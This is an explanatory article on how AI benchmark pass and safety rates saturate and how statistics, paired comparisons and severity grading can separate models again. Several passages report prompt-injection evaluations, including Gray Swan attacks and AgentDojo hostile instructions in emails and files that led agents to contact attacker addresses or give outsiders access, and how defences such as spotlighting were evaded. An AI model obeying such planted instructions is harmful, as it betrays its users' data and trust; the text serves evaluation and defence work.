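# Saturated pass rates and safety rates in AI benchmarks, and how to tell models apart again

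## What pass rates and safety rates measure, and why they flatten

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Each task, question or test case is called an item. A grader scores a model's work on each item, usually as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores also influence decisions about which models to deploy and how to regulate them.

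The grader can be a program, a second AI model or a person. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives the model a reported problem from a real software project and then runs the project's tests. The model passes only if its change makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. A conversation with a distressed user has no such test, so evaluators usually write criteria and have another model apply them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the transcript, the full record of the model's work on an item, from the outcome. If a model with booking software writes that it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

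### From single verdicts to a rate

The pass rate is the share of items that a model completes correctly, so 450 passes on 500 items is 90%. A safety rate is the share of items that get a safe response. Anthropic reported one in its September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Its "harmless response rate" is the share of harmful prompts to which the model replied without facilitating the harm. On prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product puts before the user's words) and 99.53% with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer site.

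An attack success rate is the fraction of attack attempts that produce the unsafe outcome, so lower is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on which attacks the evaluators consider, what they count as a success, and how they combine repeated attempts. The way they combine attempts can change the rate greatly. In one test in Anthropic's system card, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, trying to get the model to obey instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Against Fable 5.1 without its dedicated defences, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%), and either figure could be reported as the attack success rate.

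All these rates are averages in which each of n items contributes 1/n. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The average measures benchmark accuracy with hardly any assumptions. Using it to measure generalized accuracy assumes that the items represent the broader universe in the right proportions, but benchmark builders often just collect the items they can get. Equal weights also mean that a trivial failure lowers the rate as much as a catastrophic one, and that a faulty item counts as much as a sound one.

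### The standard error of a rate

Another sample of items from the same universe would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as independent random draws from an unseen population of questions. If each item scores 0 or 1, a rate p over n items then has the standard error

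$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a band of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval.

HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, has 164 items. A model that passes 90% of them has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 85% to 95%. The standard error of the difference between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two models near 90%, that is 3.3 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 6.5 points. Comparing the models item by item usually reduces this error somewhat. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

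The independence assumption often fails. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 items, but these are the same 250 problems in different languages, and a model that misreads a problem in one language will probably misread it in others. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

### The S-shaped curve

Suppose now that models improve at a steady pace. Their scores cannot do the same for long, because a score has to stay between 0% and 100%. Researchers in educational testing describe the squeeze with a logistic curve, and Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, apply it to language models. The model has an ability θ and the item a difficulty b, both on one continuous scale. In the simplest form, the chance that the model passes the item is

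$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When the two are equal the chance is exactly 50%.

On a benchmark where every item has difficulty 0, a model that moves from ability 0 to ability 1 raises its expected score by 23 points, from 50% to 73%. A later model that moves from ability 4 to ability 5 gains the same amount of ability, but its expected score rises by only about one point, from 98.2% to 99.3%.

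Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described the same curve for whole benchmarks in December 2025. Very bad and extremely bad models both score 0% (or 25%, if they guess on four-option multiple-choice questions), and very good and extremely good models both score 100%. A benchmark can rank models only while their scores fall between these extremes. A speaker in Epoch AI's 2026 podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said most benchmarks stay useful for a matter of months, and the really good ones for a year or two.

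Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which stretches the curve but leaves its ends flat. If half the items have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 4, the step from ability 4 to ability 5 adds 12 points instead of one. The curve is less steep lower down, where the step from 0 to 1 adds 13 points instead of 23. The score still reaches 99% by ability 8, and the next unit of ability adds only 0.6 points.

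As a result, a large improvement can look small. Anthropic's guide mentions Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo had tested the model on writing code in a single attempt, but the model had improved on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built a new evaluation, which showed the progress much more clearly.

### Why the smaller chance error does not compensate

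The standard error also shrinks near 100%. With 1,000 items, it is 1.6 points at a score of 50% and only 0.4 points at 98.2%. If the error shrank as fast as the gains do, a benchmark would separate models as well at the top as in the middle, and readers would only need to look at more decimal places.

It shrinks more slowly. The slope of the logistic curve at any point is p(1−p), so two models that differ by a small amount δ in ability differ in expected score by about δp(1−p). The standard error of that difference is √(2p(1−p)/n), treating the two results as independent. Dividing the gap by its error gives

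$$\frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}} = \delta\sqrt{\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{2}}$$

As the pass rate p approaches 1, the gain in pass rate from a small increase in ability shrinks in proportion to p(1−p), while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of p(1−p). The ratio of gain to error therefore also shrinks as the square root, and keeping it constant requires the number of items n to grow in proportion to 1/(p(1−p)). Since p(1−p) is 0.25 at ability 0 and 0.0177 at ability 4, the test needs about 14 times as many items at ability 4 to resolve the same small difference in ability.

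| Ability | Expected score | Gain from one more unit of ability (points) | Standard error with 1,000 items (points) | Items needed, relative to ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 15.0 | 1.40 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.2 | 1.02 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.9 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.1 | 0.42 | 14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4 | 0.26 | 38 |

On 1,000 items of difficulty 0, a model at ability 0 fails about 500 and a model at ability 0.2 fails about 450. Chance typically moves the difference between them by about 22 failures, so a gap of 50 is probably real. At abilities 4 and 4.2, the models fail about 18 and 15 items, and chance typically moves the difference by nearly 6, so it could easily explain a gap of 3. The remaining 980 or so items contribute almost nothing to the comparison, since both models pass nearly all of them.

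Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much one result reveals about the quantity they want to estimate. For the curve above, the information in a single item is p(1−p). *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that an item carries little information about a model's ability if the model will very likely solve it or very likely fail it. An item is most informative when the model is equally likely to solve or fail it. Balkır and colleagues give the standard error of the ability estimate as one divided by the square root of the summed information. With 1,000 items of difficulty 0, the standard error is 0.06 units for a model at ability 0 and 0.24 units for a model at ability 4.

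Since p(1−p) is the same at 2% as at 98%, the argument also holds near zero, where attack success rates end up when defences work. Anthropic's system card gives results on another Gray Swan benchmark, of 1,804 attacks that hide instructions in content the model reads. With one attempt allowed, the attack success rate was 0.6% for Claude Fable 5, 0.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.1% for Fable 5.1. On the logistic scale, the difference between 0.4% and 0.1% is as large as the difference between 80% and 50%, because in both cases the odds of a successful attack differ by a factor of about four. It is hard to tell whether Fable 5.1's real advantage is that large, because so few attacks succeeded. The card reports five successful attacks on it in 7,124 runs, including the runs in which a safety filter passed the request to an older model. A repeat of the test could easily have produced three or eight.

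### Saturation, human level and mastery

People say that a benchmark is "saturated", that AI has "reached human level" on it, or that AI has "solved" the task, often as if these meant the same thing.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) ties saturation to discriminative power, a benchmark's ability to show differences between models that are larger than its measurement error. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the top models and their scores are near the highest the benchmark allows. If the top models cluster well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. However, its index measures how tightly the top five models cluster, not how close they are to the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have stagnated instead.

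Anthropic's child-safety results include a saturated test and an unsaturated one. On single harmful requests without a system prompt, five Claude models scored between 99.90% and 100%. In longer conversations, where a simulated user tried to steer them towards harm step by step, the same models behaved appropriately throughout in 84% to 89% of cases. The margins of error were 3 to 6 points, so the second test doesn't separate the models either, but it leaves plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

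Human level is a comparison between models and people, so reaching it doesn't show whether the models still differ from one another. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives an early example. On the Visual Question Answering Challenge, which poses open-ended questions about images, the best model scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%, with almost 16 points still to gain. On ImageNet, a test of image classification, the best accuracy had risen by just 0.1 points in a year, from 91%, which looks far more like a plateau. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition, partly because many benchmarks have none and researchers measure the others inconsistently.

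Mastery is the strongest of these claims. It means that the model can reliably do the task the items represent, so a score supports it only as far as the items cover that task. The results on longer conversations show that the 100% on single requests is not evidence of mastery of child safety.

A second case from the system card concerns political manipulation. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run influence campaigns on simulated social media. Its median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, and Anthropic judged that the evaluation "appears saturated". It still declined to conclude that the model had crossed its threshold for dangerous manipulation, in part because Claude models had played the targets and real people might react differently. (The word "saturated" is a little loose here. The best scores among the earlier models were 24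 and 26, so the test does seem to separate the newest model from its predecessors. It has little room left to show how much further the newest model could go.)

Saturation is good news when the benchmark is valid and the capability is clearly defined. Akhtar and colleagues argue that convergence near the ceiling may well reflect mastery in that case, and that the sensible response is to stop looking for differences there. Developers also want saturation in a regression test, a set of items that they rerun after each change to check that nothing has broken. Anthropic's guide recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% for such tests and suggests that older capability benchmarks "graduate" into this role once models do well on them. With 500 items and a pass rate of 99%, the standard error is less than half a point, so a fall to 95% is easy to detect, but the score can improve by at most one point.

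## Testing whether a benchmark still separates the top models

To find out whether a benchmark has saturated, an evaluator takes four steps:

1. Collect the scores of the best models, all tested under the same conditions.
2. Compute the standard error of each score.
3. Compare the spread of the scores with its standard error.
4. Check whether the scores are near the ceiling.

If the spread is no larger than chance would produce, the fourth step shows whether the benchmark has saturated or only stagnated.

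Published scores are hard to compare because they often come from different set-ups. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked their results against HELM, an older collection that shared three models and 14 benchmarks with theirs. HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. The three models ranked differently in the two collections on four benchmarks where a program accepts only an exact match with the reference answer, probably because of how the models formatted their answers. On one of the four, a bracket-matching test called Dyck, Llama-2-70B produced nothing that the program could score.

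The usual formula for the standard error assumes that benchmark items are independent, so it often understates the true error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

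### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned the first three steps into a saturation index between 0 and 1. They used the five best scores on a leaderboard because most of the benchmarks they studied had results for about five to seven recent, highly capable models. Using fewer models makes the index unstable, and using more starts to mix outdated models with the newest ones.

The calculation uses only the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n. The standard error of a score s is

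$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

This is the familiar formula with one change: an "effective" size, the square root of n, replaces n itself. A test with 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. The standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models combines their two errors:

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

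Dividing the gap by its error gives a signal-to-noise ratio R, and the index S is a decreasing function of R:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

When the five scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its error. The paper sorts the results into five bins, shown here with the corresponding values of R.

| Saturation | Index S | Gap in standard errors (R) |
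|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

A benchmark with 1,000 items has an effective size of 31.6. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%, the standard error of the gap is √((0.0475 + 0.0736)/31.6), or 6.2 points. The 3-point gap is only 0.48 standard errors, which gives an index of 0.79, indicating high saturation.

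With all 1,000 items in the formula, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the same gap is 2.7 standard errors and the index is 0.0006, which is very low saturation. The results differ only because of the exponent in the effective size.

### What the effective size does to the result

The square root is a practical way to reduce the influence of benchmark size. Benchmarks in the study ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the raw n, the largest would have had tiny errors and therefore almost no saturation. Nobody estimated the exponent from data on how much items overlap.

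For a test of 1,000 items, it makes the standard error 5.6 times as large, a much bigger correction than Messing's finding would suggest. If the best model scores 95%, the fifth would have to trail it by nearly 8 points, or about six ordinary standard errors, for saturation to count as low on the index.

Switching to the full n would not by itself fix the index, because the bins would no longer fit the values it produces. If the five models are equally good and their errors are independent, the best and the fifth will still differ by chance, by about 1.6 standard errors on average. With the full n, that difference gives an index of about 0.07, or "low" saturation, even though the benchmark cannot separate the models at all. The effective size gives about 0.92, which correctly indicates that the benchmark is saturated.

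In the worked example, the correct answer is probably between the two results. Five equally good models would produce a gap of 2.7 standard errors about one time in twenty, so the result from the full item count is some evidence of a real difference, but much weaker evidence than an index of 0.0006 suggests. If the standard errors are really 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, the gap is only 1.1 to 1.6 standard errors, which could easily occur by chance.

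Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to both choices, the exponent and the number of models:

| Change of setting | Rank correlation with the original index | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% (29 of 60) |
| Exponent 0: test size ignored | 0.88 | 23.3% (14 of 60) |
| Exponent 1: every item counted | 0.92 | 18.3% (11 of 60) |

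The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, so the index is a reasonable way to compare how saturated they are. The bins are much less stable. Counting every item can only lower an index, and doing so moves 49 of the 60 benchmarks down by at least one bin.

The paper describes most changes of bin as moves between neighbours. Its own worked cases look less reassuring when recalculated with every item counted:

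| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with effective size | Index with every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| LiveBench (regularly refreshed questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77, high | 0.0002, very low |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55, moderate | under 0.0001, very low |
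| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22, low | under 0.0001, very low |

Three of the five benchmarks move by two or three bins. Of the three that had high or very high saturation, only LiveBench stays in that range, and only narrowly. The paper's count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60, about half, therefore depends heavily on the exponent, and a stricter or looser scale would give a different fraction.

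### Checking for a ceiling

The index leaves out the fourth step because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling, whether that score is 99% or 40%. An evaluator has to check the scores separately.

On Math-500 the five best scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. The leader had failed four items out of 500, so a perfect model could beat it by only 0.8 points. That is saturation. On LiveBench the index was even higher, but the top models scored only about 79%, which the paper itself describes as stagnation. (Faulty items can put the real ceiling well below 100%, a problem that belongs with the repair of benchmarks.)

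Stagnation can end, and Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as an example.

Saturation may also be permanent for some kinds of task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to benchmarks of code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, though most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that the best answer to a writing task depends on the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't contain, so no model can score much higher. The pattern fits that explanation, but noisy or harsh graders could also keep every model's score below the maximum.

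### How common saturation is, and what predicts it

Well before there was an index for saturation, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) described how common it was across AI benchmarks, but gave no numerical criterion.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found mentions of 190 benchmarks. They kept those mentioned in at least five reports and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. All had to be text-only, with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards. For each of the final 60, they recorded 14 properties that might affect saturation, including age, number of items, language, answer format and who wrote the items.

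Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 were very high. Age and number of items predicted saturation most consistently, with older benchmarks and those with fewer items being more saturated.

Older benchmarks were modestly more likely to be saturated. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age did predict saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. This is probably because developers have had longer to optimise for an old test, and its questions have had longer to leak into training data, but the study can't separate these causes from each other or from the general progress of models.

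Part of the effect of test size comes from how the index is calculated. With a best score of 95% and a fifth score of 92%, the index is 0.93 for 100 items, 0.79 for 1,000 and 0.48 for 10,000. A regression of the index on test size would therefore find an association even if size had no influence on the scores. The advice to use more items is still sound, because a larger test has a smaller error, but the study isn't independent evidence for it.

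Keeping a benchmark private made no measurable difference to saturation, and neither did using open-ended instead of multiple-choice answers. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average, which may explain the difference. Citation counts no longer predicted saturation once the researchers controlled for age. Expert authorship does seem to help, since benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

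Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support Akhtar and colleagues' rejection of the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. With four cases, the standard error on the share that is saturated is about 25 points, so even if keeping the test items secret helped substantially, this study would probably miss it. The comparison of 28 closed-answer and 31 open-ended benchmarks is better supported, but it could still miss a true difference of 20 points.

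Leaderboards are also an awkward source of data. According to the paper, one benchmark may have several leaderboards with different set-ups and AI judges, and many are out of date or leave out new models. The paper's own scores date from about the end of 2025, when the top five models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, included Grok 4 and GPT-5. Anyone checking whether a benchmark is saturated today should recalculate the index with current scores.

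The closest thing to an independent replication is *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different method and the results on individual tasks. It examined 14 benchmarks from five families and found that several models shared the top tier on 12 of them. This supports the broad finding that top models are often too close to rank. But the best scores on those 12 ranged from 36% to 87%, so most of them look stagnated rather than saturated. The only benchmark with a score near 100% was Tau2 Telecom, a customer-service test for telecoms, where the leader scored 98.25% and was alone in the top tier, ahead of six other models.

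The two methods can also disagree about a single benchmark. LiveBench had nearly the highest possible saturation index, yet Xu and colleagues found one clear leader among 81 models on 318 of its tasks. The two results come from different snapshots, so the models' scores may have spread out between them. But the methods also differ, since the saturation index uses only total scores and compares them as if each model had taken a separate test.

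### Comparing models item by item

Models on a leaderboard have usually answered the same questions, and ignoring this when comparing them wastes information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates this with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may just have had easier questions. The same 10-point difference is stronger evidence that one student is better if both took the same exam, because neither had easier questions.

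Suppose that on 1,000 items model A scores 96.0% and model B scores 94.5%. If the two results came from separate samples of items, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{1000} + \frac{0.945 \times 0.055}{1000}} = 0.0095$$

The 1.5-point difference is 1.6 times this error (z = 1.6). Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 11% of the time, so most researchers would call the result inconclusive.

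The results on individual items might look like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 935 | 25 |
| A fails | 10 | 30 |

The models have the same result on 965 items, and those items favour neither of them. All the evidence is in the other 35, where A alone passes 25 and B alone passes 10. If the models were equally good, each of these disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, a standard method from the 1940s, compares the two counts:

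$$z = \frac{25 - 10}{\sqrt{25 + 10}} = 2.5$$

The exact chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is 1.7%. The scores are the same as before, but the evidence that A is better is now fairly strong.

Pairing helps more when the models fail on more of the same items. If A's and B's failures were independent, A would pass about 53 items that B failed, B would pass about 38 that A failed, and McNemar's test would also give z = 1.6. If B failed every item that A failed and 15 more, z would be 3.9. In practice, failures overlap because some items are hard for every model.

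Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, turned this into a calculation of how many items a comparison needs. Let δ be the difference between two pass rates and σ² the variance of the item-by-item difference, where each item counts +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. Then the required number of items is

$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

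With this many items, a real difference of size δ has an 80% chance of showing up as significant at the 5% level. In the example above, σ² is 0.0348 and the answer is about 1,200 items. Treating the results as separate samples would put it at about 3,150. The actual test has 1,000 items, so it falls slightly short of Kotawala's standard even though z is 2.5. (The standard amounts to asking for a z of at least 2.8.)

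He applied the method to five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, comparing every pair on four benchmarks. Pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons did not meet the standard. Every gap of 2 points or less was unresolved, every gap above 5 points was resolved, and results in between were mixed.

Several common power calculators, including G\*Power, give the number of items needed for each of two separate groups. Evaluators who try to correct for testing both models on the same items by multiplying that number by one minus the correlation between the models get only half the items they need. In Kotawala's example of models at 65% and 60%, this shortcut gives 515 items when the correct number is 1,028.

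Pairing doesn't remove the problem of related items. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 items, Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved when he treated the items as independent, and six when he accounted for the 14 subjects they came from. The fourth and fifth models differed by 6.6 points, a gap that 432 independent items would be enough to resolve. But the gap came mostly from particular subjects, and a different mix of subjects might have changed it. Accounting for this raised the number of items needed to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

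These figures also show how severely the square root in the saturation index discounts the number of items. It would treat MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items as about 110, whereas grouping by subject reduced them to the equivalent of about 6,400 independent items for the median pair of models and about 380 for the worst pair.

A model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, which also adds noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates this from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, at a pass rate near 50%, a paired comparison of single answers has a standard error of about 4 points, so it can only detect differences of about 8 points or more. Averaging many answers to each question can bring that down to between 2 and 4 points.

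### When there are more than two models

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual paired methods are built for two models, while K models form K(K−1)/2 pairs. The top five models on a leaderboard form ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 40%.

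The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For ten pairs, z then has to exceed 2.8 instead of 1.96, and the difference between models A and B above would no longer be significant. The correction is needed if someone picked out this pair because it had the most impressive gap among the top five, but not if they had planned from the start to compare only A with B. Applied to all 40 of Kotawala's comparisons, the correction doubles the number of items required and raises the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

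Picking the top model by its score also biases that score upward. The model at the top of a leaderboard is usually both good and lucky, and the luck will not carry over to new items. Xu and colleagues estimated the size of this "winner's curse" by resampling the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and reranked all the models each time. They measured how much higher the winner scored on each draw than on the full benchmark, averaged this excess over 5,000 draws, and scaled it down to match a test of 500 tasks.

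In a snapshot from February 2026, two of the 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%. The estimated inflation was 0.9 points, so their expected score on fresh tasks was 78.3%. That correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the SWE-bench Verified record during 2025.

The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues computed a range of ranks for each entry that covers at least 80% of the draws, then grouped entries whose ranges share a rank. The leading group had 13 entries, or 24 when the ranges covered 95% of the draws.

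Some of these ties are unsurprising because entries can share a model. Each entry combines a model with the software that lets it work on code, and three of the top seven used Claude 4.5 Opus. A tie between those three is little evidence of whether the benchmark can separate different models.

To check the correction for the winner's curse, the researchers repeatedly split each of the 14 benchmarks in half, chose the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. The leader's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and 0.7 points after. The researchers warn that the method may overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise, which is common at the top of a leaderboard.

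### Other criteria in use

Evaluators have no agreed test for whether a benchmark still separates models, and the available tests can give quite different results. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses three measures: the width of the confidence intervals relative to the spread of scores, the share of neighbouring models whose intervals don't overlap, and the number of models statistically tied with the leader. The second can miss significant differences, so overlapping intervals are poor evidence that two models are equally good. In the example of models A and B, the 95% intervals (94.8% to 97.2% and 93.1% to 95.9%) overlap, although the paired test finds a significant difference.

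*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends confidence intervals for ranks instead of scores, based on tests that compare the models. Most readers use a leaderboard to see how models rank, and a result such as "this model is somewhere between first and sixth" tells them that directly. It also makes it easy to see when the top models are too close to separate.

A much simpler criterion is the gap between the best model and the median model. Desai and colleagues called a benchmark saturated if this gap was less than 5% of the possible range of scores. Only four of their 56 benchmarks were saturated by this measure: two safety benchmarks, DecodingTrust Stereotype and CIVICS, and two older language tests, BoolQ and IMDB. This differs from the 29 out of 60 partly because the benchmarks were different, but also because the criterion is far more lenient. Their 53 models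 included some with only half a billion parameters, so the median model was well behind the best. If the top five models all scored about 99% and the median model scored 90%, the benchmark would not count as saturated, even though it would be useless for choosing among the top five. The lenient criterion was good enough for their purpose, which was to correlate the rankings of all 53 models across benchmarks.

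## Grading and weighting failures by severity

Suppose an evaluator runs two office agents through the same 200 cases, and each behaves safely in 196 of them, a safety rate of 98%. Agent A's four failures are all reversible mistakes, such as a calendar entry on the wrong day. Two of Agent B's failures are similar, but in the other two it gives an outsider lasting access to the user's files. More cases or a sharper statistical test would not separate the agents, because the two rates really are equal. The agents differ in the severity of their failures, meaning how bad the consequences are.

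*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found only two with severity-weighted measures. Without such measures, a benchmark can count an unnecessary notification the same as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account. The survey recommends including severity-weighted harm scores in a minimum reporting standard.

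Weights are the most arbitrary part of the exercise, so they should come last:

1. Define the levels of severity by their consequences, before looking at any results.
2. Grade each failure by the worst thing the agent did in that case.
3. Report how many failures fall at each level, and describe the worst ones individually.
4. Calculate a weighted total only if a decision requires a single number.

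For agents A and B, the third step is enough:

| | Safe | Reversible mistake | Lasting access for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 196 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent B | 196 | 2 | 2 |

### A seven-level scale for agents' actions

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, built a severity scale for agents that use tools, based on whether the user could undo an action, whether the action reached anyone else, and whether it gave someone new powers, such as standing access to a file.

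| Level | Worst outcome in the episode |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | The agent attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | An effect on another party, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | An expansion of privilege |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that grow more severe |

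A program assigns the severity level from the agent's tool calls, using a table of the effects of the 24 tools in the test environment, only ten of which can change anything. It counts an action only if the details match the attacker's goal, for instance by naming the same outside address, so that the agent isn't penalised for sending an email the user asked for. The program doesn't use the benchmark's own verdict, so other evaluators could apply the method where no such verdict exists. However, the attacker's goal must name a recognisable target, and Owiredu-Ashley left out one attack because its goal did not.

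The order of the levels reflects some debatable value judgements. Any effect on another party outranks any effect on the user alone, so an unwanted calendar invitation to an outsider is L4 even if the user can cancel it, while permanently deleting the user's only copy of a document is L3. The scale also doesn't account for how much is at stake, so sending an outsider a trivial note and sending them a medical record are both L4. Some grades also depend on the software. Adding text to a file is irreversible in the test environment, whose drive keeps no earlier versions, but would be reversible in many real ones, so anyone who borrows the scale needs to rewrite the table of tools.

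### What grading added to the attack success rate

Owiredu-Ashley graded 410 episodes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and calendar entries that an agent reads. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did nothing harmful in 200 episodes. All 94 harmful episodes came from the fourth model, GPT-4o mini, which is older and cheaper.

| GPT-4o mini | Episodes | L0 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | Attack success rate |
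|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, no defence | 50 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 48% |
| Main test, spotlighting | 50 | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| Second test, no defence | 55 | 28 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Second test, tool filter | 55 | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each model's attack success rate, 48% for GPT-4o mini and 0% for the other three, already shows that the harm was concentrated in one model, though the paper lists this among the things that severity grading reveals. Grading also can't separate the other three models from one another, since they had no failures to grade.

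The tool filter removes dangerous tools from the set available to the agent. It cut the attack success rate measured by the benchmark from 40% to 0%. One episode still reached L4, because the agent contacted the attacker's address through a tool that the filter had left in place. The benchmark didn't count this episode as a successful attack because its success check covered only one kind of action.

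This catch was useful but had little to do with severity, since a pass-or-fail check that searched every tool call for the attacker's address would also have found the episode and reported a rate of 1 in 55. Better detection also explains part of the results in the main test. Without a defence, the program placed 35 of 50 episodes (70%) at L3 or above, while the benchmark counted 24 successful attacks (48%). The 11 extra episodes matter to a defender, but a grader doesn't need seven levels to find them.

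Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. It lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks it failed to stop became more dangerous.

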